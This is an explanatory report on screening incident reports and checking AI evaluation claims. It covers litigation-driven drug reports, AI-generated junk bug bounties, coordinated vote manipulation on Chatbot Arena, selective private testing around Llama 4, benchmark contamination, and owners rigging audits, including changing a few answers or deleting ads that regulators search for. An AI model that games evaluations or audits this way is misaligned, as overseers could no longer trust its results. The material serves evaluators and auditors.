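Deleting the reports labelled as coming from lawyers doesn't solve the problem. When Qi and colleagues did that, 46 of the 47 drugs they had flagged still looked suspicious, and 35 did when they kept only health professionals' reports. A lawyer's client can file as an ordinary consumer, or the report can arrive through the manufacturer with the occupation left blank. *Safety reporting of Essure medical device* (Zou, Davis and colleagues, 2023) examined 4,994 reports from 2018 about a contraceptive implant made by Bayer. Bayer had submitted 90% of them, and where the form gave the reporter's occupation, it was "Other" in 90% of cases. A reader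 who relied on these source labels would have missed that 73% of that year's reports cited litigation, according to the FDA's *Problems Reported with Essure*.

A flood of reports about one product can also hide problems with others. *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals* (Brennan, 2019) describes how two FDA officials used an algorithm to identify litigation-related reports, then searched for suspicious pairs of drug and harm with and without those reports. Of 209,198 pairs, 90% appeared either way, but about 4% appeared only after the officials removed the litigation-related reports. They were responding to a study of two drugs that had found little distortion. Both findings can be right, because the effect depends on how heavily people have sued over a drug. For metoclopramide, a stomach drug, 65% of the 27,918 reports were litigation-related.

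The same thing could happen in an AI incident database. Suppose it holds 100 reports about developer A, 10 of them about privacy leaks, and 900 about other developers, 45 of them about privacy leaks. Developer A's ratio is (10/90) / (45/855), or about 2.1, which is worth investigating. Campaigners then file 200 privacy complaints about developer B. A's ratio falls to (10/90) / (245/855), or about 0.4, so A now looks better than average even though its products haven't changed.

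### Comparing dates and finding duplicates

Lawyers' advertisements may not be the main cause of stimulated reporting, even though US firms spend about $114 million a year on television advertisements seeking people injured by a drug or device. *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting?* (Tippett and Chen, 2020) compared a year of this advertising with 412,901 FAERS reports on 28 groups of drugs. It found no significant link between the amount of advertising and the number of reports. The number of reports did rise and fall with FDA safety actions, Google searches and news coverage.

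A rise in reports may also prompt the FDA to act, so cause could run in both directions, but regulators' announcements still belong on any timeline of publicity. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* notes that French reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, more than doubled after a warning in 2001. A regulator that treats such a rise as independent confirmation of its warning is partly counting reports that the warning itself prompted.

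Filing dates can mislead as well. Between June 2020 and March 2021, Bayer reported 57,802 events to the FDA that it had found in social media posts obtained through the Essure litigation. Most of the events with dates had happened in 2016 or earlier, so a chart by filing date would show a surge at least four years late. The FDA cautioned that some of the events might have been reported before, and that the descriptions often had too little detail to determine this.

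When reports contain more detail, analysts can match them field by field. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports* compared FAERS reports in pairs and found that almost 1% were repeat entries with the same drugs, reactions, event date, age and gender. Qi and colleagues matched a narrower set of 12,392 records on drug, treatment start date, event date, sex and country, and dropped 1,215 as probable duplicates. They warn that a match isn't proof, because two patients can share all these details. A single typing error can also hide a true duplicate.

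### Machine-written bug reports

Many software projects pay outsiders who find security flaws, through programs called bug bounties. curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ran one until January 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*, more than 15% of submissions used to describe real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5% while the number of submissions doubled, so curl's maintainers read twice as many reports and found fewer flaws. When Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, asked submitters follow-up questions, some pasted in an AI system's answers.

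curl concluded that the bounty gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", in words quoted by TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Some of these people were presumably being dishonest, while others may have trusted a tool that was wrong. The maintainers had to do the same work in either case.

Stenberg's *curl security moves again* (2026) reported that submissions dropped substantially after the payments ended. By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), they had risen to about double the 2025 rate. Almost every reporter now used AI, yet 15% to 16% of the reports were again real vulnerabilities. curl had stopped paying and switched reporting platforms twice, and AI tools had improved in the same months, so it's hard to say what raised the quality. A rule against machine-written reports would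 now exclude nearly all of the genuine ones.

Good reports can overwhelm a project too. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complaining of "enormous duplication" as different people find the same flaws with the same tools. In October 2026, the curl project started asking people to report its less serious flaws in public, partly so that more people could help assess them.

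GitHub, a platform for hosting software, now requires a working demonstration of each flaw, and reports in categories it has already ruled out can lower the sender's reputation score. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* reports that Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source programme on 1 October 2026 because most of the automated submissions were invalid.

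Apple limited how many reports one researcher can have open at a time. According to HotHardware's *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, Bynario, an Italian start-up, reached its limit after finding more than 50 potential flaws in three weeks. This stopped it from reporting a flaw that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. Apple later contacted Bynario to review the flaw by hand. A cap based on past accuracy would have penalised Bynario less for being productive.

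### Coordinated votes on leaderboards

Public votes need screening as well. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for AI models, a user asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Voters with a favourite model can distort these rankings, as can developers' private testing. Hiding the names gives limited protection because models have recognisable styles.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated how many dishonest votes it would take to change the ranking. The researchers ran simulations on about 1.7 million past votes, without interfering with the real site. It took 696 votes to move the second-placed model to first and 3,127 to move the fifth-placed model to first. Near the bottom, where models had received fewer votes, 381 votes were enough to lift a model four places.

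Users can't choose which models they see, so a dishonest voter has to run many more comparisons than they vote on. The 696 votes needed about 45,000 comparisons. A voter who ran that many from one account and voted on fewer than 2% of them would be easy to spot, though an attacker could spread the work over many accounts.

The researchers also tested statistical checks that estimate how likely an honest voter would be to produce a given voting record. Suppose honest voters prefer a particular model in half of its match-ups, and one account prefers it in 18 out of 20. About one in 5,000 honest voters would favour it at least that often by chance. Among 100,000 honest voters with 20 such votes each, that is about 20 people, so the result justifies a closer look but not an automatic ban.

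A check of this kind catches people who back one model and otherwise vote at random. It largely fails against people who follow the published ranking in all their other votes, because their votes then resemble everyone else's. To catch them, the researchers added small random errors to the published ratings. People who copy the ranking also copy the errors, which distinguishes them from honest voters, who judge the answers themselves. Larger errors catch more cheats but make the ranking less accurate for everyone else, which is a serious drawback for a leaderboard that buyers rely on.

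Making each vote more expensive seems more practical. The researchers estimated that an attack would cost about $440 if the site had no protections. If the site ignored votes on repeated questions, they estimated that an attacker would pay about $2.20 per comparison, or $99,000 for the 45,000 comparisons. A large company could still afford that if it valued first place highly enough, and an attacker could also hire people to vote by hand.

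Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, limits on voting speed and checks for malicious users. Its operators began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots, while working with researchers. As of January 2025, they knew of no attempts to manipulate the rankings, but they may have missed a careful attempt, or nobody may have tried.

### Screening an AI incident report

An incident database should check who is filing without publishing their names. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold a person's identity, or that a credential could show only that a real person is responsible. The database can then count people as well as reports, and withhold any total that depends on too few separate filers. This stops one person from posing as 50, but 50 real supporters of a campaign could still file reports.

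A working demonstration is a good test for software flaws but a poor one for many AI harms, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next day or its developer may have updated it. More useful evidence would be an exported conversation, the time it took place and, where relevant, a medical or repair bill. The developer's logs could often confirm what the reporter says happened, so as soon as a serious report arrives, the database's operators or the regulator should ask the developer to preserve them.

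Staff should group near-identical reports by the event they describe as well as by wording, so that 40 people describing one outage count as 40 witnesses to one incident. Such reports can be honest, since people may draft complaints with the same AI tool or be harmed in the same way by one fault. If 40 reports share a template, staff can ask each sender for a detail the template doesn't supply, such as what they were using the system for.

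To judge whether a rise in reports is unusual, analysts can plot the events by the date they happened and mark news stories, lawsuits and official warnings on the same chart. They can also compare the system with similar ones that had no publicity. Analysts should run the analysis with and without the doubtful reports, as the FDA officials did. If the conclusion is the same both times, they don't need to determine the filers' motives.

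Weak reports are worth keeping as leads, outside the published counts, because a later report from an unconnected person may match one of them. The curl team wants to publish every report after dealing with it, labelled as valid or invalid. This works for software flaws, but it could expose someone who reported a chatbot's advice about suicide. For AI incidents, it would be safer to publish the number of rejected reports and the reasons for rejecting them.

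### Paying reporters to predict each other

When nobody can check a report against outside evidence, peer prediction tries to encourage honesty by rewarding reporters according to how well their reports predict other people's. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser set out the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005).

Suppose Ana and Ben separately test the same AI systems and report whether they saw a fault. In past records of 100 systems, both saw a fault in 8, only Ana did in 12, only Ben did in 12, and neither did in 68. So when Ana sees a fault, the chance that Ben does too is 40% (8 out of 20). When she doesn't, the chance is 15% (12 out of 80).

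Paying Ana and Ben for matching reports would fail because, even after seeing a fault, Ana would expect Ben to report none and would earn more by reporting none too. Peer prediction instead treats her report as a forecast of Ben's. If she reports a fault, that counts as a 40% forecast that Ben will report one, and if she reports no fault, it counts as a 15% forecast. It pays her $100 × (1 − *e*²), where *e* is the difference between the forecast and the result, and the result is 1 if Ben reports a fault and 0 if he doesn't.

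| Ana's report | Payment if Ben reports a fault | Payment if Ben reports none | Average if Ana saw a fault | Average if Ana saw none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | $64.00 | $84.00 | $76.00 | $81.00 |
| No fault | $27.75 | $97.75 | $69.75 | $87.25 |

If Ben is honest, Ana earns an average of $6.25 more by being honest too, whatever she saw. That might be enough for a tester with no other interest in the result, but not for a litigant who expects thousands of dollars from a bad report.

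Collusion also defeats the scheme. If Ana and Ben agree to always report no fault, each earns $97.75 every time, compared with an average of $85 for honest reports, and their reports add no information to the database. A shared bias can do similar damage without any agreement. Suppose both have read an alarming news story, and Ana thinks there is a 60% chance that Ben will report a fault because of it. Even if she saw nothing wrong, she would expect $72 for reporting a fault and $55.75 for truthfully reporting none.

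People do find these strategies in practice. In a 2014 experiment, *Trick or Treat*, Xi Alice Gao and colleagues found that participants under peer prediction learned to coordinate on uninformative reports, while most participants without its rewards told the truth. The method also needs at least two people who saw the same thing. It could suit a panel of paid testers who don't know one another, but it is of little use for a report from someone who was alone with a chatbot when it did harm.

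### The cost of turning victims away

Strict screening saves work but loses more genuine reports. Suppose a database receives 1,000 reports, 50 of them genuine. A light screen rejects 60% of the bad reports and 4% of the genuine ones, leaving staff 428 to read and losing 2 genuine reports. A strict screen rejects 95% of the bad reports and 40% of the genuine ones, leaving about 78 to read and losing 20 genuine reports. Compared with the light screen, the strict screen saves staff from reading about 19 reports for each extra genuine report it loses. That trade may be sensible for minor software bugs, but it looks bad for serious injuries.

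Reports about Essure show how much a strict screen could miss. From 2013 to 2015, most were voluntary reports from women who had received the device. The FDA ordered a prominent warning and a new safety study in 2016. A database that accepted only health professionals' reports would have excluded those from the women. It would also have kept very little from 2018, when Zou and colleagues could identify only three reports from physicians. Excluding lawyers' reports would have lost serious cases too, since six of the ten reports involving deaths that year came from lawyers.

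The screen that Qi and colleagues used has the same weakness. It removed glutamine, a sickle-cell drug, from their list of suspected drugs because consumers reported all 22 of its cases. Sickle-cell disease can itself damage bone, so the drug may well not have caused these cases, but the screen would have removed it even if it had.

Database operators could screen reports of severe harm less strictly, although some people would then exaggerate. They could also read a random sample of rejected reports to estimate how many genuine ones they are losing. They should check who sent the rejected reports, because a law firm or an organised campaign can meet a demanding evidence rule more easily than an injured person acting alone. A strict screen can therefore increase the share of accepted reports that come from interested parties.

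## Checking evaluation scores for selection and tuning

Dishonest voters can move a ranking, but a developer can often mislead readers about how good its model is just by publishing a true score. Five ways of doing this are common, and each leaves different signs.

| How a true score misleads | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The developer tests many versions in private and publishes only the best result | The lead shrinks when somebody tests the same model again |
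| It submits a special version for ranking | The version that customers get scores lower |
| It gives its own model more time, attempts or tools than its rivals | The gap narrows when every model gets the same settings |
| The model's training data included the test questions (contamination) | The score falls on new questions of the same difficulty |
| It changes the benchmark, or the rival it compares itself with | The number of questions or the rival's version differs from the last announcement |

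None of these proves intent. Training data gathered from the web can include test questions by accident, and choosing the best of several versions is ordinary engineering. But a buyer usually only needs to know that the score is misleading.

### The best of 27 equal models

Suppose a developer makes 27 variants of a model, all with a true score of 1,300 points. Each test has a standard error of 10 points, the typical size of its random error. A single variant has about a 2% chance of scoring 1,320 or more. With 27 variants, the chance that at least one does is 46%, and the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

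| Variants tested | Average excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |
| 100 | 25 |

The first few tries matter most. A limit of 10 variants would still leave three quarters of the excess that 27 produce.

In practice, some variants really are better than others. Suppose their true scores vary with a standard deviation of 15 points. The best result will then be about 36 points above the average variant, of which about 25 points are real and 11 are luck that a retest would remove. The 25 points are a legitimate gain for the developer, but they may matter little to a customer. For example, a variant that voters prefer for its chatty style may be no better at reading contracts.

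The calculation also assumes that the errors in the variants' scores are independent. That is roughly true when different users vote on different questions. On a fixed benchmark, all the variants answer the same questions, and similar variants tend to get the same ones wrong. Shared luck raises all their scores together, so the developer gains nothing from it by picking the highest scorer. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the excess from 27 equal variants falls from 20 points to 10.

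Outsiders can't measure this correlation because they never see the losing variants. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore ask how many unreported variants a developer could have tested before its published lead stopped being statistically convincing. In their illustrations, a developer that tested 27 related variants needs as large a lead as one that tested between 5 and 19 independent ones. They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on fixed benchmarks. Of 394 comparisons between neighbouring models from different developers, 391 were too close to be statistically convincing even if no developer had tested unreported variants.

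A leaderboard by itself also selects for luck, because the top model has probably been a little lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks on which 173 models had scores. They repeatedly drew random subsets of the tasks, re-ranked the models on each subset, and recorded how much higher the winner scored on that subset than on all 500 tasks. After scaling for the smaller number of tasks in each subset, they estimated that the top score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high.

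That is small, but so are most new records. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The method couldn't clearly separate the top 13 models. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Keeping the questions secret doesn't help, because the winner's curse comes from having a limited number of them. A reader can treat a one-point lead on a few hundred questions as a tie without suspecting anyone of misconduct.

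### 27 private variants before Llama 4

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, let developers test unreleased models in private. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied how developers used this private testing. They combined records of about two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025, and collected about 5,800 more themselves to identify the private models.

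In March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard between January and March, and academic laboratories had none. Developers could see the results and withdraw any model they didn't want to publish.

Developers also received very different amounts of data. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of all comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a start-up, was 3.3%. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received about 30%. A model that appears more often gets a more precise score, and its developer sees more of the questions users ask.

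Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the operator's code listed only 47 as retired. This affected about 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. Removing models can distort the rankings because the Arena infers many of them indirectly. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it ranks A above C even if the two have never been compared. This works poorly when the questions change. The share of questions in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that is good at Russian but was removed early would keep a score based mostly on other languages. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

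The researchers also ran three experiments:

- They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model made by Cohere. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.
- They submitted two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.
- They trained three copies of a model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena questions marked by an AI judge, the copies beat a Llama model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

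The third experiment shows how a developer can raise one score without improving its model overall, but not how much real developers gained this way.

### The operator's reply

The operator, now called Arena, disputed much of the study, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed. It had helped Cohere, which employed several of the researchers, test nine unreleased models in 2025. The researchers had disclosed that Cohere competes on the leaderboard and that they began the study after noticing that a Cohere model appeared unusually rarely. Arena also had an interest, since it was defending its own product and relies on developers to supply models.

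Some of the disagreement was about definitions. Arena said the share of data that went to open models was 40.9%, and objected to a claim that it was only 8.8%. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the researchers' own estimate to 38.6%, close to Arena's.

The more important dispute is about how much private testing raises a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but elsewhere reports about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that the result depended on the assumed spread of the variants' scores. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixed real differences between variants with luck. That criticism is fair, and the paper's two estimates are inconsistent, so neither is reliable.

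Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The best of 50 equally good variants scores about 2.2 standard errors too high, so 11 points implies a standard error of about 5. The two identical copies had wider margins of error, which imply a standard error of about 11 if they are the usual 95% intervals. With that standard error, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many votes a model has when its developer picks the winner.

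Arena also pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so their scores don't differ meaningfully. But a developer that could publish either score would still choose the higher one, 1,069.

Arena's strongest argument was that new votes reduce the excess over time. If a lucky variant has 3,000 old votes and receives 3,000 new ones, an 11-point excess falls to about 5 or 6 points. The excess disappears only if the leaderboard discards the old votes.

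Arena also stressed that it publishes only the score of the model that a developer releases. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected that model developers can look at the private scores before deciding what to release. He asked for a note beside each top model giving the number of variants tested and their scores.

### The Llama 4 version that was ranked

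When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1,417 for its Maverick model. That score put Maverick second on the leaderboard, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*. But the score belonged to "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a different version from the one people could download.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the operator said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters. The operator published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, promised to change its rules and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. That version ranked 32nd, according to the technology site Skila AI. Luck in choosing among 27 variants probably can't explain a gap of 30 places, so the customisation must account for most of it.

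Some evidence about intent comes from Yann LeCun, then Meta's outgoing chief AI scientist, who told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that, by his account, the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was well placed to know, but he was also starting his own company and was openly critical of Meta.

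Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle had earlier blamed differences between cloud services for others' failure to reproduce the results, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. Those differences could explain why the downloadable model performed unevenly across services, but not why Meta advertised another version's score. Meta hadn't completely hidden the difference between versions, since careful readers could notice the word "Experimental" in the advertised version's name.

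### Arena's rules in late 2026

Arena changed some of its rules over the next 18 months. It introduced a "preliminary" tag on 18 September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. If a developer tests a model anonymously and then releases it, the score keeps this tag until the model has enough new votes. Arena had planned to require 2,000 new votes, and only when a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The rule it adopted covers more models but doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

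Developers can also launch a model on Arena up to two weeks before its general release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated in April, requires them to confirm in writing that the Arena version and the released version are identical. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Under this rule, a company in Meta's position would have had to disclose the difference or make a false written statement.

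In late October 2026, the rules in force in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* kept both protections but met only some of Singh and colleagues' five recommendations.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private score permanently | Not adopted: developers receive the results privately and may withdraw a model |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Not adopted: developers may test several, as far as Arena's capacity allows |
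| Remove equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Choose models for comparison fairly | Partly adopted: public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List every removed model | Adopted for models retired from comparisons |

As recently as September 2025, the operator, then called LMArena, had a policy of favouring high-scoring models when choosing which to show (LMArena, 2025). Giving models equal chances of being shown is therefore a real improvement. But the rules still don't require listed scores to be published with the number of private variants behind them, which readers would need to correct for selection. Private testing is common enough for this to matter. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests and just over 400 public models.

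Arena can discard old votes. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, without giving a reason in the changelog. If it did the same for every privately tested model, the published scores would no longer include the luck from choosing the best variant.

### Settings, benchmarks and baselines

A score depends on both the model and the settings used to test it. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each task, and its attempts are independent. With one attempt per task, it scores 60%. If the developer allows two attempts and counts a task as solved when either succeeds, it scores 84%. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because a model tends to fail the same hard tasks again. Printing the two-attempt score beside a rival's single-attempt score is still misleading.

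Arena labels many entries with the amount of reasoning effort, such as "High" or "Max". Some labels also name the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task. Readers can use these labels to compare entries with the same settings. Other choices are less visible. Arena's April 2026 rules let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, but the later rules don't mention this option.

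Changes to a benchmark can be just as important. Suppose a model solves 400 of 500 tasks, for a score of 80%. Its developer then drops 40 tasks as faulty, all of which the model had failed. The score rises to 87%, although the model still solves only 400 tasks. The 40 tasks may really have been faulty, so a reviewer should check whether the developer rescored competing models on the same 460.

Arena openly changed two of its measures in autumn 2026. Its measure of how well models respond to correction had given credit for fixing a mistake but not for avoiding one. Arena changed the formula on 30 September, explained why and promised to publish recalculated past scores. It changed another measure on 12 October and warned that many models had changed position. Scores that a company announced in early September therefore can't be compared directly with the October rankings, because the measures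 were different.

### Looking for contaminated scores

In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that contamination raised scores by an average of 8.82 percentage points across six benchmarks, and that most detectors performed close to chance on reasoning models.

The simplest check is to compare dates. Questions written after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that audits record the time between a benchmark's release and the end of a model's training. It also notes that regularly replacing the questions prevents contamination but doesn't detect it in old scores.

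A tester can check whether a model has been tuned to a test's questions by writing new questions of matched difficulty and comparing the model's scores on the two sets. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this with school arithmetic in 2024. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new questions, while many of the leading models showed little sign of such tuning.

The error rates depend on the number of questions. Suppose a tester uses 500 old and 500 new questions, and the model scores about 80% on the old ones. If the tester accepts a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a clean model, the comparison will catch a 9-point inflation about 95% of the time but a 3-point inflation only about 30% of the time.

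Those figures are right only if the new questions are exactly as hard as the old ones. If they are slightly harder, every model's score will fall, and clean models will look contaminated. Models trained before the old benchmark existed can serve as a control group. If a suspect model drops by 6 points and the control models drop by 4, only 2 points are left to explain, which could easily be chance.

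Another check uses the order of the questions. Many public benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order, so a model that has never seen the file should be no more likely to favor that order than any other. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) turned this idea into a statistical test. In a simple version, the tester measures the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order, and then in 999 random orders. A model that has never seen the file will assign the highest probability to the published order only about once in 1,000 tests.

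The guarantee covers only false alarms, so the test can still miss a model that learned the questions in a different order, reworded or scattered across many web pages. It also needs the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide, and it can't be used on a benchmark whose questions are ordered from easy to hard. Early results varied. The original paper found little evidence of widespread contamination in four public models, while *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which used a strict 1-in-1,000 threshold, flagged every model it tested except one.

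Newer detectors don't depend on the order, but they have been disappointing. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three of them on 25 models, mostly in cases where the right answer was known. Only 201 of 335 results were correct, or 60%. In one set of 32 checks, half on data the models had seen and half on data they had not:

- LLM Dataset Inference got 28 right. It compares a model's confidence on the suspect text with its confidence on similar text that it has never seen. Elsewhere in the study, it produced false alarms when the two texts differed in style.
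- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference got 12 right. It generates its own comparison text, but a typical benchmark is too small for it to do this well.
- CoDeC got 16 right by flagging everything. It checks whether showing the model another example from the same dataset makes it less confident, which can be a sign of memorisation.

Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that records of what went into the training data remain the most reliable evidence. A positive result from one of these detectors is therefore a good reason to ask for those records, but it isn't strong enough evidence to accuse a developer of cheating.

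The third main approach is to keep some questions private. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) supports this by showing that models trained on public test sets achieved strong leaderboard scores without generalising to other tasks. If a benchmark has public and private halves of equal difficulty, a much larger score gap between them for one model than for its rivals suggests contamination or tuning. The error rates are the same as for newly written questions, so a private set of 100 questions will miss many cases. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) recommends rewording private questions as well, to see whether a model depends on particular phrasing.

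A private question may not stay private after its first use, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers receives every question. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions users asked on Chatbot Arena in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. A developer that had kept the December questions would have seen part of the next month's test. A benchmark's operator can reduce the risk by running the model on its own computers or by having the developer agree by contract to delete the questions.

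### A checklist for a submitted score

Six requests cover most of these problems, but each leaves something out.

| Ask for | Would have caught | Would not have caught |
|---|---|---|
| The number of attempts, including withdrawn ones | Selection among Meta's 27 private variants | A special version, contamination, or attempts the developer doesn't declare |
| The exact model version | The difference between the ranked and downloadable Llama 4 models | Lucky selection of a version that the developer did release |
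| The settings for the model and its rivals | Extra attempts, more reasoning effort or a better harness | Private tries and contamination |
| Full logs of every question and answer | Dropped questions and scoring mistakes | Whole test runs that the developer left out |
| A rerun by somebody else | Luck on a live leaderboard; a special version, if the rerun uses the public model | Contamination, if the rerun uses the same questions |
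| A plan registered before testing | A change of benchmark, baseline or scoring rule after seeing the results | Tests that the developer ran before registering |

Yang and Chen want leaderboards to ask for the number of candidates and a record showing that the developer fixed the list before seeing any results. These requests work much better together, because the number alone is easy to understate, and a developer can honestly report 10 candidates after using the scores of the first nine to design the tenth. A brand name is not enough to identify the exact version, and proving that a paid service still runs that version takes separate checks.

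Rerunning a winning variant on the same 500 questions can't show whether it won because those questions happened to suit it, since they would suit it again. Only new questions, or new votes on a live leaderboard, remove that kind of luck.

Some leaderboards already do much of this. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for machine learning on tables of data, publishes every attempted submission. Submitters provide their code and sign a statement that they have used the test data properly and not manipulated the results. The maintainers review the code and rerun a random sample before verifying an entry, and unverified entries go on a separate leaderboard. These checks are easier for small models than for frontier systems, which cost more to run and whose developers rarely share their code.

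A buyer who can't get all six should probably start by rerunning the public model on new questions from the buyer's own work. This deals with lucky selection, special versions and most contamination, and the buyer controls the settings. The rerun needs a fair number of questions, though. With 100 questions and a score of about 80%, the standard error is 4 points, so the buyer could detect a badly inflated score but couldn't choose between two models a few points apart.

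## Auditing a system when its owner can see the test

Fresh questions are a good test of a live system only if its owner doesn't know them in advance. Regulators in Japan used to search for scam ads on Facebook and Instagram in Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. According to a December 2025 Reuters investigation that drew on internal documents and was carried by Carrier Management, Meta employees worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were using to find scam ads. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent.

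Within a few months, the staff were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent legislator told the local media that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the advertiser identity checks that Meta had feared. Meta had estimated that checking every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue. Meta added the tactic to a playbook for other markets, including the United States, Europe and India, and compiled keyword lists for each country to imitate what regulators might search for. It also changed the library so that its systems rechecked every ad that turned up in a new search, which meant that a regulator's search could trigger the removal of the ads the regulator was trying to count.

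Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, replied that there was nothing misleading about this, because the company removes such ads from its platforms as well as from the library. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year. The deletions protected some people. But Stone also argued that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform, which follows only if the regulators' searches turn up a fair sample of all the scam ads. Suppose there are 10,000 scam ads and the searches find 500. If Meta deletes those 500, the same searches will find none, while 95% of the scam ads are still running. The fall in user reports is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the regulators' keywords, although Meta counted the reports itself.

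In December 2026, the European Commission said it had found "millions of these deceptive advertisements" on Facebook and Instagram, according to CNA's *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026) notes that the finding is preliminary and that Meta firmly rejects it. The finding also concerns a different market, so it doesn't show how many scam ads remained in Japan.

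When a system's owner knows the test, a good result may show only that the owner prepared for it. Knowing the scoring rule can be enough to prepare, even without the exact questions. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) models a platform that knows how an auditor scores posts and what the pass mark is. The platform can replace a post with one that means the same but scores lower.

Regulators can't always test in secret. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) points out that auditors currently have to notify platforms before an audit, which gives the platforms time to prepare.

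### How few answers an owner has to change

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) calculates how easily an owner can cheat in a black-box audit, in which the auditor sees only the system's answers. In its example, the auditor tests for discrimination by sending the system a list of applicants, called the audit set, and comparing the approval rates of two groups. The owner passes if the rates differ by no more than a set tolerance.

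Suppose the audit set has 400 applicants, 200 from each group. The system would approve 120 people in group A (60%) and 80 in group B (40%). The gap is 20 points and the tolerance is 10, so the owner has to hide 10 points. It can raise group B's rate to 50% by changing 20 of that group's refusals to approvals in the audit, without changing the system that real applicants use.

In general, the owner needs to change at least (gap − tolerance) × (size of the smaller group) answers. Hiding one point in this audit would take only two changes. Cheating is even easier when the groups are unbalanced. If group B had only 40 of the 400 applicants, four changes would hide the same 10 points.

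The auditor can try to catch the changes with canary queries, whose true answers it already knows from another source. If the owner changes the answer to a canary, the auditor will notice. Godinot and colleagues give the detection probability as

1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>,

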